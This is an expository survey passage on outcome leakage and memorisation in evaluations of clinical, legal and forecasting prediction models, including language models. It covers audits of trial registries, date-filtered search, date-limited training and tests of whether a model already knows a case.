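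Epic released a revised model in 2022, and it does much better on the same kind of audit. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which Tuttle and colleagues cite for their comparison, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan's. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the doctors' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients and did worse in all four systems.

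So a sepsis model doesn't have to depend on doctors' suspicion, although several features of the study probably flatter version 2:

- All four systems had tuned it on their own past patients.
- The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, and doctors probably recognised many of those quickly.
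- Staff could see version 2's alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define sepsis in this study. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models, so Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited.
- The comparison with doctors used one result per stay, the method that Tuttle and colleagues criticise.

False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results for version 1 still matter because more than 100 healthcare organisations were using it in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2.

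### Billing codes and time stamps

Ramadan and colleagues, whose patient with abdominal pain appeared in the first section, reversed the audit by removing every input except the suspect one to see how well it predicted the outcome alone. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019. The patient died in about 2% of these admissions.

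The researchers trained three standard models only on billing codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The models predicted death in hospital with AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that used the same data with many more inputs. The codes most strongly associated with death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A model that depends on codes recorded later in the stay is no use to a doctor on the day of admission.

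Ramadan and colleagues then looked for the same mistake in the literature. Among 100 frequently cited studies that built prediction models from MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, 92 predicted something that would happen during the current admission, and 37 of those 92 used that admission's diagnostic codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this. They suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, which outsiders are less able to check, but they have no evidence on that.

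The results of the 37 studies are inflated by different amounts. A diabetes code often records something that doctors knew years earlier, so a model that uses it loses little accuracy when it is used in practice. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 models without the codes, so their review measures how common the mistake is but not how much it changed each result.

Keeping only the codes flagged "present on admission" can still leave in information recorded after the decision. American hospitals attach this flag to conditions that a patient already had on arrival, even if nobody knew about them yet. Coders add the flag after they assign the codes, so it is available no earlier than the codes are. For example, if a patient arrives with unspecified abdominal pain and is later diagnosed with appendicitis, a coder can correctly flag the appendicitis as present on admission. A model given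 that code on arrival would have the diagnosis before any doctor had examined the patient.

Time stamps have a similar weakness, because some of them record when a measurement or sample was taken, not when a tool could have used the result. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using storage times. They suggest arranging each patient's record in the order in which the system stored it, which imitates what a live tool would receive. Developers should trace each input's source and ask clinicians and data staff whether the input is really available at the chosen prediction time. Published papers should briefly state the source and timing of each class of input so that readers can check them.

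The rule needs data that many archives lack. MIMIC has no time stamps for its diagnostic codes and keeps only the final set, so researchers who use it have to leave out the current admission's codes. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, although a hospital may still revise them during a payment dispute. Researchers can also use the problem list, a doctor's running list of a patient's conditions, if each entry has a time stamp, but MIMIC doesn't include problem lists.

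### Inputs that give the answer away

*Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) describes an error that correct time stamps wouldn't have prevented. The error was in a model that used statewide health records to predict who would develop high blood pressure within the next year, with an AUC of 0.870. Its developers highlighted demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness as important predictors, but five of the top six predictors in the full ranking, published in an appendix, were common blood pressure drugs.

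The patients were taking these drugs before the prediction, so an audit that checks only dates would not remove the drugs from the data. The model had probably found people who already had high blood pressure but whose diagnosis had not yet been recorded. A doctor can find those people by reading the list of drugs. The size of the error is unknown because Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did not have a corrected result. They asked the developers to publish one without the drugs.

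The effect was measurable in a second example, a model that predicted which Covid-19 patients would go into intensive care. One of its inputs was mechanical ventilation, which patients usually receive only after they reach intensive care. Removing that input lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64. Among patients the model predicted would go into intensive care, the share who did fell from 49% to 17%.

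In some datasets, the label is calculated from the inputs. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) examines two public datasets on which researchers had trained autism screening models, reporting accuracies above 95%. In the toddler dataset, a child counts as positive if the score on a ten-question checklist is above 3. The models received the answers to those ten questions, so learning the scoring rule was enough to predict the label. Ben Ammar and Karamti merged this dataset with the other, larger one, which covers older children, adolescents and adults. When they removed the questionnaire answers and kept age, sex, family history of autism and history of jaundice, the best AUC was 0.766.

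The 0.766 is hard to use because it measures how well a person's background predicts a questionnaire result. A screening tool may legitimately use the questionnaire answers, which parents or the people being screened give before any decision, and removing them does not fix the label, which still comes from the questionnaire. To find out whether any of these models can detect autism, researchers would need diagnoses made independently of the questionnaire.

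### Forecasting a judgment or classifying one

Research on predicting court rulings has the same problem with text, because the easiest documents to collect are published judgments, which courts write after they have decided. In *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases*, Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017) used the text of rulings and reported an F1 score of 96%. This score combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. They also studied how much of the judge's reasoning they had to mask to imitate a real prediction.

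*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) proposed separate names for two tasks that researchers had been calling prediction. Forecasting uses only text that existed before the court decided, while classification uses text that the court or someone else wrote afterwards. Classification can help scholars study which facts and arguments go with which rulings, but someone deciding whether to bring a case needs a forecast.

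The European Court of Human Rights describes the facts of a case both before and in its judgment, so the two descriptions can be compared on the same cases. When the court passes a complaint to the government concerned, often years before the judgment, it publishes a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, along with its questions for the government. The judgment then has its own section on the facts. Medvedeva and colleagues trained models on one kind of text or the other to predict whether the court had found a violation of human rights, and always tested them on cases from a later year than the training cases. The table gives the accuracy of H-BERT, a language model adapted for long documents, and the accuracy of answering "violation" every time, calculated from the number of violations in each test set.

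| Year of judgment | Always answering "violation" | Classifying the judgment's facts | Forecasting from the earlier summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 84% | 68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 92% | 65% |
| 2020 | 67% | 56% | 62% |

In 2018 and 2019, the model scored far higher when it used text that the court wrote later, while the forecasts beat the constant answer by only seven or eight points. Classification also did better in tests on 2016 and 2017 cases. The reversal in 2020 is unexplained. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the texts, the vocabulary, the countries involved and the court's policies, and found nothing unusual. All their models did worse that year than the constant answer, partly because they were trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, which makes a model less likely to predict the more common result.

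The difference between the two tasks may not be entirely due to hindsight. The judgment's facts were slightly longer on average, but trimming them to the length of the summaries barely changed the results of a simpler model. Medvedeva and colleagues take this as a sign that the ruling influences how the court writes up the facts. Another possible cause is that the early summary gives only the applicant's side, whereas the judgment also includes the government's side and the findings of the court's investigation. The judges had that material before they decided. For a tool meant to advise them at that point, 92% is too high an estimate and 65% may be too low, and these texts can't show what the right figure is.

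Medvedeva and colleagues also describe an American study in which researchers tried to predict whether the bar association would investigate or close a complaint about a lawyer's misconduct. The best F1 score was 0.52 using the complaint's text alone, and adding facts such as the lawyer's history raised it only to 0.55. It reached 0.70 when the models also received the allegation codes that intake staff had assigned. Such a code contains a professional's first judgment of the case, as a doctor's order for a blood culture does in the sepsis example.

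According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), a systematic review by Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually forecast them. Many of the others used the text of the final judgment, including the verdict.

### How common leakage is, and what audits miss

The broadest count of such errors is in Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), which gathered reviews and found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They have kept adding to the list on a Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. When last updated in May 2024, the list had 648 papers in 30 fields.

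Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than this reference does, so most of the 648 papers may not have used information from after a decision. Many failed to keep training data separate from test data, for instance by letting the same patient appear in both. Nine of the 41 reviews on the list mention timing errors or inputs that a model should not have had. Those nine account for 242 papers, 156 of them from the review of court predictions. The list also includes the hypertension model, as a single paper.

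The total also depends on where people have looked. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call it a vast underestimate, because in many fields where researchers check systematically, they find leakage in most of the papers they sample. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers put more effort into reviewing earlier work. The count therefore can't be used to tell which fields have the most errors, or what share of all published models is affected.

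Reading a paper is usually not enough to check it for leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan reran four studies that predicted civil wars and reported that complex models beat logistic regression. All four studies contained leaks, and one used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression. None of the errors was visible in the papers, so the two researchers had to go through the code to find them. They now ask authors to fill in a form that justifies, step by step, why their results are free of leakage.

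Even with the code and data, an audit finds only the leaks that someone thinks to look for. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues point out that no statistical test can detect leakage. An auditor has to know how each input is produced and whether it could result from the outcome. A suspiciously high score is a useful warning, but a leaking model can also have an ordinary score. The Covid-19 model's AUC was only 0.76 with the ventilation input included.

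Some leaks are hard to anticipate, and an auditor who removed brain death, cardiac arrest and every other alarming diagnosis could still miss them. In one of the models that Ramadan and colleagues trained on billing codes, the 17th most important code was for a superficial injury to the cornea, a scratch on the surface of the eye. The researchers guess that staff document such minor problems when a patient has nothing worse to treat, so the code indicates that the patient is stable.

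Deleting inputs also can't remove what a model learned before the test. A language model may have been trained on the judgment or a news report about it. It could then give the right answer from the earliest summary of the case, even after an auditor removed every document written after the decision.

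## Tests of whether a language model already knows the case

Published cases enter a language model's training data mostly through text collected from the web. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes one training collection, FineWeb, which holds 15 trillion English tokens (words or parts of words) from 96 snapshots of the web. Training adjusts a model to make each token of a text more probable given the tokens before it. If a page describes a clinical trial and then reports that the sponsor stopped it early, training makes "stopped" a more probable continuation of that description. Registry entries, journal articles and news stories may repeat the same facts, which strengthens the association.

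The file of the 71-year-old woman from the first section stays inside the hospital, so a model is unlikely to have trained on it unless her doctors publish a case report. Court judgments, registered drug trials and resolved forecasting questions are usually public, so a model may have trained on them.

Deleting names from the prompt does not hide a published case, because the remaining details can identify it. A pair of drugs, a primary endpoint and detailed eligibility criteria can together match only one trial. If the description is close enough to text the model was trained on, the model is more likely to give the outcome reported in that text.

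### An audit of 675 cancer trials

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) measured leakage through the inputs and through memory on the same cases. Four language models estimated the probability that a Phase 3 cancer trial, a large late-stage test of a treatment, would run to completion. The 675 trials came from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and sponsors had completed 509 of them and stopped 166. The prompts gave the condition, treatments, endpoints, type of sponsor, number of patients enrolled and up to 6,000 characters of eligibility rules, but no title or registry number.

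The number of patients enrolled leaked the outcome. ClinicalTrials.gov shows a trial's planned enrolment before it starts and later replaces it with the actual number. If a sponsor plans for 600 patients and stops after 282, the current record shows 282. The registry keeps every earlier version of a record, so Fezzi could recover the planned figures and test planned and actual enrolment separately as predictors.

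| Used alone to rank the trials | AUC |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment | 0.455 |
| Actual enrolment | 0.659 |
| Actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment | 0.755 |

The median ratio was 1.02 for completed trials and 0.47 for stopped ones. A conventional machine-learning model (a gradient-boosted tree) trained on older trials had an AUC of 0.716 with actual enrolment among its inputs and 0.556 without it, so this field accounted for about three-quarters of the model's improvement over chance. The four language models depended on it much less. Without it, their AUCs fell by 0.024 to 0.051, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, still scored 0.899.

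To test whether the models recognised the trials, Fezzi gave them each trial's design fields without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked for the registry number and outcome. A registry number has eight digits that nobody could work out from a trial's design, so a correct one is strong evidence of memory. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial would not have been a useful test, because each answered yes for 89% to 99% of the trials.

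The evidence that the models remembered outcomes is less clear. The outcomes that a model reported remembering had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.82 when used as forecasts. Some of these memories must have been guesses, because between 30% and 53% of the trials that a model remembered as stopped had finished. Claude ranked the trials whose number it could produce better than the rest (0.919 against 0.849), while DeepSeek did equally well on both. A model can also know a trial without producing its number, so the remaining trials aren't a clean comparison group.

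Another prompt contained only the registry number and title, and invited the model to use whatever it remembered. Every model came within 0.016 of its score on the full design without enrolment. These scores may not come from recall alone, because a title usually names the drug and the disease, and a prompt with only the condition and treatments gave AUCs of 0.73 to 0.87. Part of that performance could reflect legitimate knowledge of which kinds of drug tend to have problems, but testing on the old trials can't separate such knowledge from memory of the particular trial.

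### Why the date of the results is the wrong date

A common check for memorisation is to group cases by date and see whether a model does worse on the newest. Fezzi first grouped the trials by the date their results appeared in the registry. Without enrolment, Claude's AUC was 0.915 for results posted by 2022, 0.887 for 2023 and 2024, and 0.886 from 2025 on. With enrolment included, the AUC of the tree, which can't have memorised anything about these trials, fell from 0.789 to 0.550. An evaluator might conclude that the newest trials were harder and that Claude handled them through skill.

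That conclusion would be wrong, because Claude was already familiar with even the newest group, and memory of all three groups would produce a flat curve. All 675 trials had collected their main data by 16 December 2025, about half a year before Claude's training cutoff, and Claude returned the registry number for 66% of the newest group.

The tree's decline had a different cause. Stopped trials with recently posted results had usually run longer and enrolled more patients before stopping (a median of 358, compared with 63 in the oldest group), so low enrolment no longer identified them as stopped. The tree was intended as a control for difficulty, but its decline reflected how fast this leak of the outcome faded.

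### Trials that ended after the cutoff

A fairer test uses outcomes that did not exist when training ended. Fezzi found 136 more cancer trials, 35 of them stopped, whose registry status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, the published training cutoff of GPT-5.5. The models received the last version of each trial's record from before the status changed, with enrolment left out.

| Model | Published cutoff | AUC on the 675 older trials | AUC on 136 trials final from December 2025 | AUC on the 43 of these final from July 2026 |
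|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not stated | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

On the 136 trials, only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than chance. The models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on memory, or because the newer trials were harder to predict. The older set contains only trials with posted results, while the newer trials were still open in the registry in late 2025. For eight of the nine that stopped after June 2026, the stated reasons were sponsor decisions, funding, recruitment or drug supply, which are hard to foresee from a trial's design. The tree without enrolment scored about the same on both sets (0.556 and 0.566), but both scores were so close to chance that they would hardly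 reflect a difference in difficulty.

Fezzi's window test is meant to separate the two explanations using the gap between the models' training cutoffs. Outcomes from the first half of 2026 could be in Claude's training data but not in GPT-5.5's. If Claude's advantage comes from memory, its lead should be largest on the trials that became final in that window.

| Trials | Whose training could include the outcome | Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 in AUC |
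|---|---|---|
| 675 older trials | Both, with few exceptions | 0.055 |
| 93 final from December 2025 to June 2026 | Claude only | 0.010 |
| 43 final from July 2026 | Neither | 0.237 |

The lead was smallest where remembering the outcomes should have increased it most. Two similar comparisons involving Gemini showed differences in the same direction, but their intervals included zero. Fezzi takes this as evidence that remembered outcomes do not drive the differences between models, but states that it does not prove the models remember nothing.

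All three comparisons use the same 43 trials as their baseline, and only nine of those stopped. Ranking one of the nine last instead of first changes the AUC by a ninth, or 0.11. Fezzi accepts that the large leads on the 43 trials are probably partly noise. The near-tie on the other 93 trials is stronger evidence, although its 95% interval includes leads of up to 0.09 for Claude.

The test is also weak evidence about older cases. Training data contain few texts from the last months before a cutoff, so Claude may have learned little about trials that ended in spring 2026 and a lot about trials that ended in 2021. Memory could therefore still account for much of its 0.899 and part of its small lead on the 675 trials. For someone choosing a tool to screen new trial designs, 0.722 is the better guide, though 93 of those 136 outcomes preceded Claude's own cutoff.

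The registry can also take months or years to record that a trial has ended. Of the 136 trials, 27 had finished collecting their main data before 2024, so some outcomes may have been public long before the registry updated the trial's status. The models ranked in the same order under a stricter selection that excluded such trials.

### Published puzzles and unpublished patients

In medicine, Brodeur and colleagues made a simpler before-and-after comparison. Besides the emergency patients described in the first section, they tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 143 diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. According to their preprint, the model's pretraining data ended in October 2023. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of the cases published before that cutoff and 73.5% of those published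 after it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.59).

These percentages correspond to 87 of 109 cases before the cutoff and 25 of 34 after it. With so few later cases, the comparison can't detect a moderate effect. A standard 95% interval for the change after the cutoff runs from a rise of about 10 percentage points to a fall of about 23, so memory might have contributed nothing or quite a lot. The dividing line is also uncertain, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can be a few months later than the published one. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Carneiro said the check makes contamination unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and that only a prospective study could avoid the problem. "Unlikely" seems slightly too strong a conclusion to draw from 34 cases. The check does show that o1-preview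 can solve many of these puzzles without having read the answer, provided the published cutoff is about right.

The six diagnostic cases from the first section came from a collection that its owners have kept unreleased to stop models from memorising it. GPT-4 had a median score of 92% on these cases, and o1-preview had a median of 97%. Six cases are too few to compare the models, but these results make it hard to argue that such scores depend on having seen the answers.

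The emergency patients are stronger evidence because their records came straight from a hospital's files. No journal or website had published these cases with their diagnoses, so o1 could not have learned the answers there. It outscored the two physicians both at triage (67.1% against 55.3% and 50.0%) and after the emergency physician had examined the patient (72.4% against 61.8% and 52.6%). However, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London pointed out in the same collection that OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so outsiders cannot check what it contains.

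Unpublished records protect only against memorisation, and the inputs can still contain the answer. The preprint lists a "presumptive diagnosis" among the items the nurse recorded at triage, so o1 may have started with a professional's guess. The 67.1% figure therefore does not measure how well o1 could do with symptoms and vital signs alone. All the patients came from one Boston hospital, and a model may do worse where patients or note-taking habits differ.

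In an interview for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, interpreted the result narrowly. He said the models' diagnostic performance "holds with real clinical data" and is not just a product of tidy written cases.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Unpublished records and recent outcomes are scarce, so many researchers use old public cases and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before all of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and about 275 after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023.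 If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

Without the instruction, the models' Brier scores were far better on questions that resolved before their cutoffs. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If they are right, the instruction would fail most often on famous court cases and well-known drug trials.

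The older questions were only slightly easier for people. Forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, so differences in difficulty probably explain little of the models' gap between the two sets.

Reading a model's explanation does not reliably reveal the leak. Some violations are obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited parliamentary votes it was supposed to ignore. But 98.8% of explanations from models trained to reason at length contained no forbidden information, even though these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. If a model correctly rates a ceasefire as unlikely and cites the history of similar wars, a reader cannot tell from the text whether it also used the outcome.

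Li and colleagues also compared two models with different cutoffs, much as Fezzi did, but got the opposite result. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training ran to around the end of that year, did better than GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024. Their Brier scores were 0.136 and 0.204. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

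The two results can both be right. News sites report elections and ceasefires thousands of times within days, while a status change in a trial registry may get no coverage, so a model is much more likely to learn about elections and ceasefires in its last months of training. DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have learned about the events leading up to an outcome without learning the outcome, which would still be leakage in a replay with a decision time in January 2023. Evaluators whose cases were in the news therefore can't take reassurance from Fezzi's window test.

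### Giving the same facts a false date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) developed a check that needs no new outcomes. They asked three open models from 2025 to forecast American interest rates, inflation and growth a year ahead. They gave each model the latest figures and told it not to use any other knowledge from the preceding three years or later. They then repeated the request with the same figures and restriction, but changed the date of the forecast to February 2030. If a model uses only the permitted information, its forecasts should not depend on the date.

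The researchers repeated this test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. All three models failed it for all three variables. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008 (an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%), the models usually forecast the start of a recession when the prompt gave the real date, but emphasized inflation more when it gave a date in 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified the recession forecast with a sensible argument about low interest rates that mentioned no later event, so only the comparison with 2030 gave reason to suspect that the model was using knowledge of what happened next.

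A model might fail for reasons unrelated to memory, for example because it treats some years or months differently. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the forecast between dates that were all in the models' future. The forecasts usually changed much less, although one model, Qwen3, showed a seasonal pattern in its growth forecasts. Passing would not prove that a model isn't using knowledge of later events, since it might use that knowledge equally under both dates.

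They also ran a version in which the prohibition began on the date of the forecast itself, as it would in an ordinary replay. The models failed again, but they may have either used later events or drawn on detailed background about the period, such as the pandemic in a forecast dated May 2021. Using that background is fair, because real forecasters had it in 2021. It can still make the replay's results too optimistic, because the model will have no such background for periods after its training ends.

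The method suits economic figures because growth of 0.8% could occur in any year. It would be harder to apply to a drug trial or a court case, because the details often reveal when it took place.

### Scoring the reasons a model gives

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to measure how much of a forecast's reasoning depends on later information. Their system splits a model's explanation into single claims and searches for the date when each became public. It also estimates each claim's contribution φ, the average change in the forecast's score when the claim joins different combinations of the others, known as its Shapley value. With ℓ equal to 1 for a claim that became public too late and 0 for the rest, the leakage score is:

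leakage = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

If three claims contribute 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is too recent, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

The researchers tested the measure on 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs of all three models in the study. Without search access, the models scored 0.2% to 0.6%, so the measure rarely gives false positives. On 1,942 older questions, with an instruction to respect the date, they scored 1.0% to 5.2%. These low scores are not very reassuring, because the measure covers only what a model writes down, and Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from later knowledge even when the explanations show no sign of it.

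Zhang and colleagues also built a system called TimeSPEC, which removes claims that fail the date check, looks for older evidence and makes a new forecast from the surviving claims. They tested it on tasks that depend on later knowledge to different degrees. In one, a model was asked to rank groups of five stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, using only what investors knew before the pandemic. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation to the true ranking, it scored 0.704 with a simple instruction about the date and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Its apparent skill, measured as its score above 0.5, was therefore more than 40% lower with TimeSPEC.

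For 100 US Supreme Court cases, with the decision time set between the oral argument and the ruling, the leakage score fell from 11.7% to 5.9% and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers infer that memory added little, since earlier law is a good guide to rulings. The model may instead have remembered some rulings and found legitimate legal reasons for them. It can't have remembered most of them with confidence, though, because its Brier score was still about 0.18, and forecasting 50% every time would give 0.25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks leaked knowledge without removing it. The final forecast still comes from a language model with its memory intact, using a prompt that describes the case.

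### Models trained only on older text

The surest way to keep a model from learning a case's outcome is to train it only on text from before the decision. Kelly and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on web text in chronological order and saved a version at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. In principle, an evaluator could use the 2015 version on cases decided in 2016. The later training that teaches a model to follow instructions can also reveal later events, so they removed examples that mention such events.

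Date-limited models are much weaker than the models hospitals or courts would consider using. Kelly and colleagues conclude that excluding later text reduces performance very little, but their largest model averaged 58.1% across seven tests of common sense and general knowledge, compared with 69.2% for Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. On a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 35.1% and 54.9%. Some of the gap may come from differences in training other than the date limit. An evaluator can therefore learn little about a stronger tool from a bad result with a date-limited model.

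Date-limited models, which are trained only on text up to a set date, may be better used to measure how much memory inflates a test. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents models whose knowledge ends as early as 1999 and suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size. That comparison mixes the effect of later knowledge with every other difference in how the models were built. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which models of the same family, trained up to different years, score the same news headlines to predict stock returns. It finds that later knowledge inflates the results. In a similar task, Kelly and colleagues found that portfolios based on their date-limited models did almost as well as those based on models with later knowledge, so the size of the effect varies.

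*DatedGPT* also checks that its date limits hold by measuring perplexity on texts from successive years. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For the model with the 2020 limit, it began to rise steadily at about that year, as expected if no later text had entered its training data. However, a date limit on training does not stop a model from finding the outcome through a web search during the test.

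## Leaks through search results and the choice of cases

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. To test one on an old question, a researcher has to give it the web as it stood before anyone knew the outcome. Most researchers try to do this with an ordinary search engine's date filter, which is supposed to return only pages from before a chosen day.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and used the date each question opened as its decision time. For each question, they fetched about 100 pages through Google's filter and about 100 through DuckDuckGo's, which returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded every page for information from after that date, on a scale from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (gives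 the answer).

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the decision time | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak (grade 3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The shares of questions flagged are sensitive to rare grading errors. With 100 pages per question, a grader that wrongly gave the top grade to one page in 200 would flag about 40% of questions by mistake. The grader agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of 134 pages, but the effect on forecasts is better evidence that the leaks are real.

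To measure that effect, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages graded 3 or 4. Clean pages barely helped, so a researcher who trusted the date filter could have mistaken the leak's effect for skill at research. The size of the gap doesn't apply to every replay, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model received about five leaky pages without the many clean ones that a real search would include.

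Pages can leak outcomes in several ways. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches before 2024, Google returned a database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's date would not have caught the leak. A page can also leak an outcome by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

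Leaks are more common for older questions, because pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained information from after the decision time when that time was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for 2025.

Another approach is to have a language model check every page before the forecaster reads it. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, tested five models on 61 old questions. The models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with unrestricted web access, and between 23 and 35 when the checker removed later information.

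The checker may cause part of that drop by removing too much. It receives the correct answer and deletes pages that strongly hint at that answer, including some that a forecaster could have read at the time. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, cite a forecast of award nominations that the checker withheld because it matched the outcome, although it had appeared two days before the announcement. A checker that removes correct predictions but keeps wrong ones leaves worse evidence than a live forecaster would have had. Wang and colleagues therefore built a checker that receives neither the question nor the answer and judges only the timing.

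### Rankings learned later

Even if every search result predates the outcome, the order of the results can leak information about it. A search limited to pages from 2018 still uses today's ranking system, which reflects what people have found important since then.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues collected examples of possible leaks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 returned results about conflict in the Middle East, while one for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, showed no similar slant. These examples suggest that later events changed the order of the results, but they don't prove it, since nobody can rerun the search engine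 of 2018.

Checking each page can't fix this, because each page is legitimate on its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple formula based on word counts, or with models trained before the decision time. Either method may return pages that are less useful than those a modern search engine would find.

### Memory that the tool has stored

Some tools also store information from earlier uses, such as past searches or users' corrections. If an evaluator freezes the documents but loads the tool's current memory, the replay tests a combination of old documents and newer memory that never existed in practice.

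In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in search systems that look for the tables and passages needed to answer a request. The systems stored the results of each search and used them to rank documents for similar requests. The researchers ran every test request twice on the same documents, once with a memory that contained only results from earlier requests and once with a memory that could also contain results from later ones. Both runs could use up to 32 stored results, and neither could use the results of the request being tested.

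Adding later results to the memory raised the share of relevant documents found in the top 100 by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points across 12 settings. But when the memory held only earlier results, that share was 6.6 to 14.4 points lower than with no memory. Access to later results hid 33% to 48% of that loss, so a developer who used the full memory in a replay might have kept it when it should have been removed.

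The researchers also simulated a helpful memory, which stored the documents users would have clicked if they always recognised the relevant ones. It improved results by 4.7 to 19.0 points when limited to earlier requests, and including later requests added another 4.1 to 9.6 points.

These numbers come from document search and may not hold for forecasting or medicine, but the remedy applies more widely. If a hospital's tool has stored doctors' corrections since January, a replay of a patient's case from March should use the memory as it stood in March. The hospital can rebuild that memory only if it has kept a log of when each entry was added.

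### When being in the test reveals the answer

A tool without search or memory can still benefit from the way researchers choose the cases. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The question resolved when she died in 2022, so a test run in 2025 could include it. If that test contains only resolved questions, a forecaster who knows that it is 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

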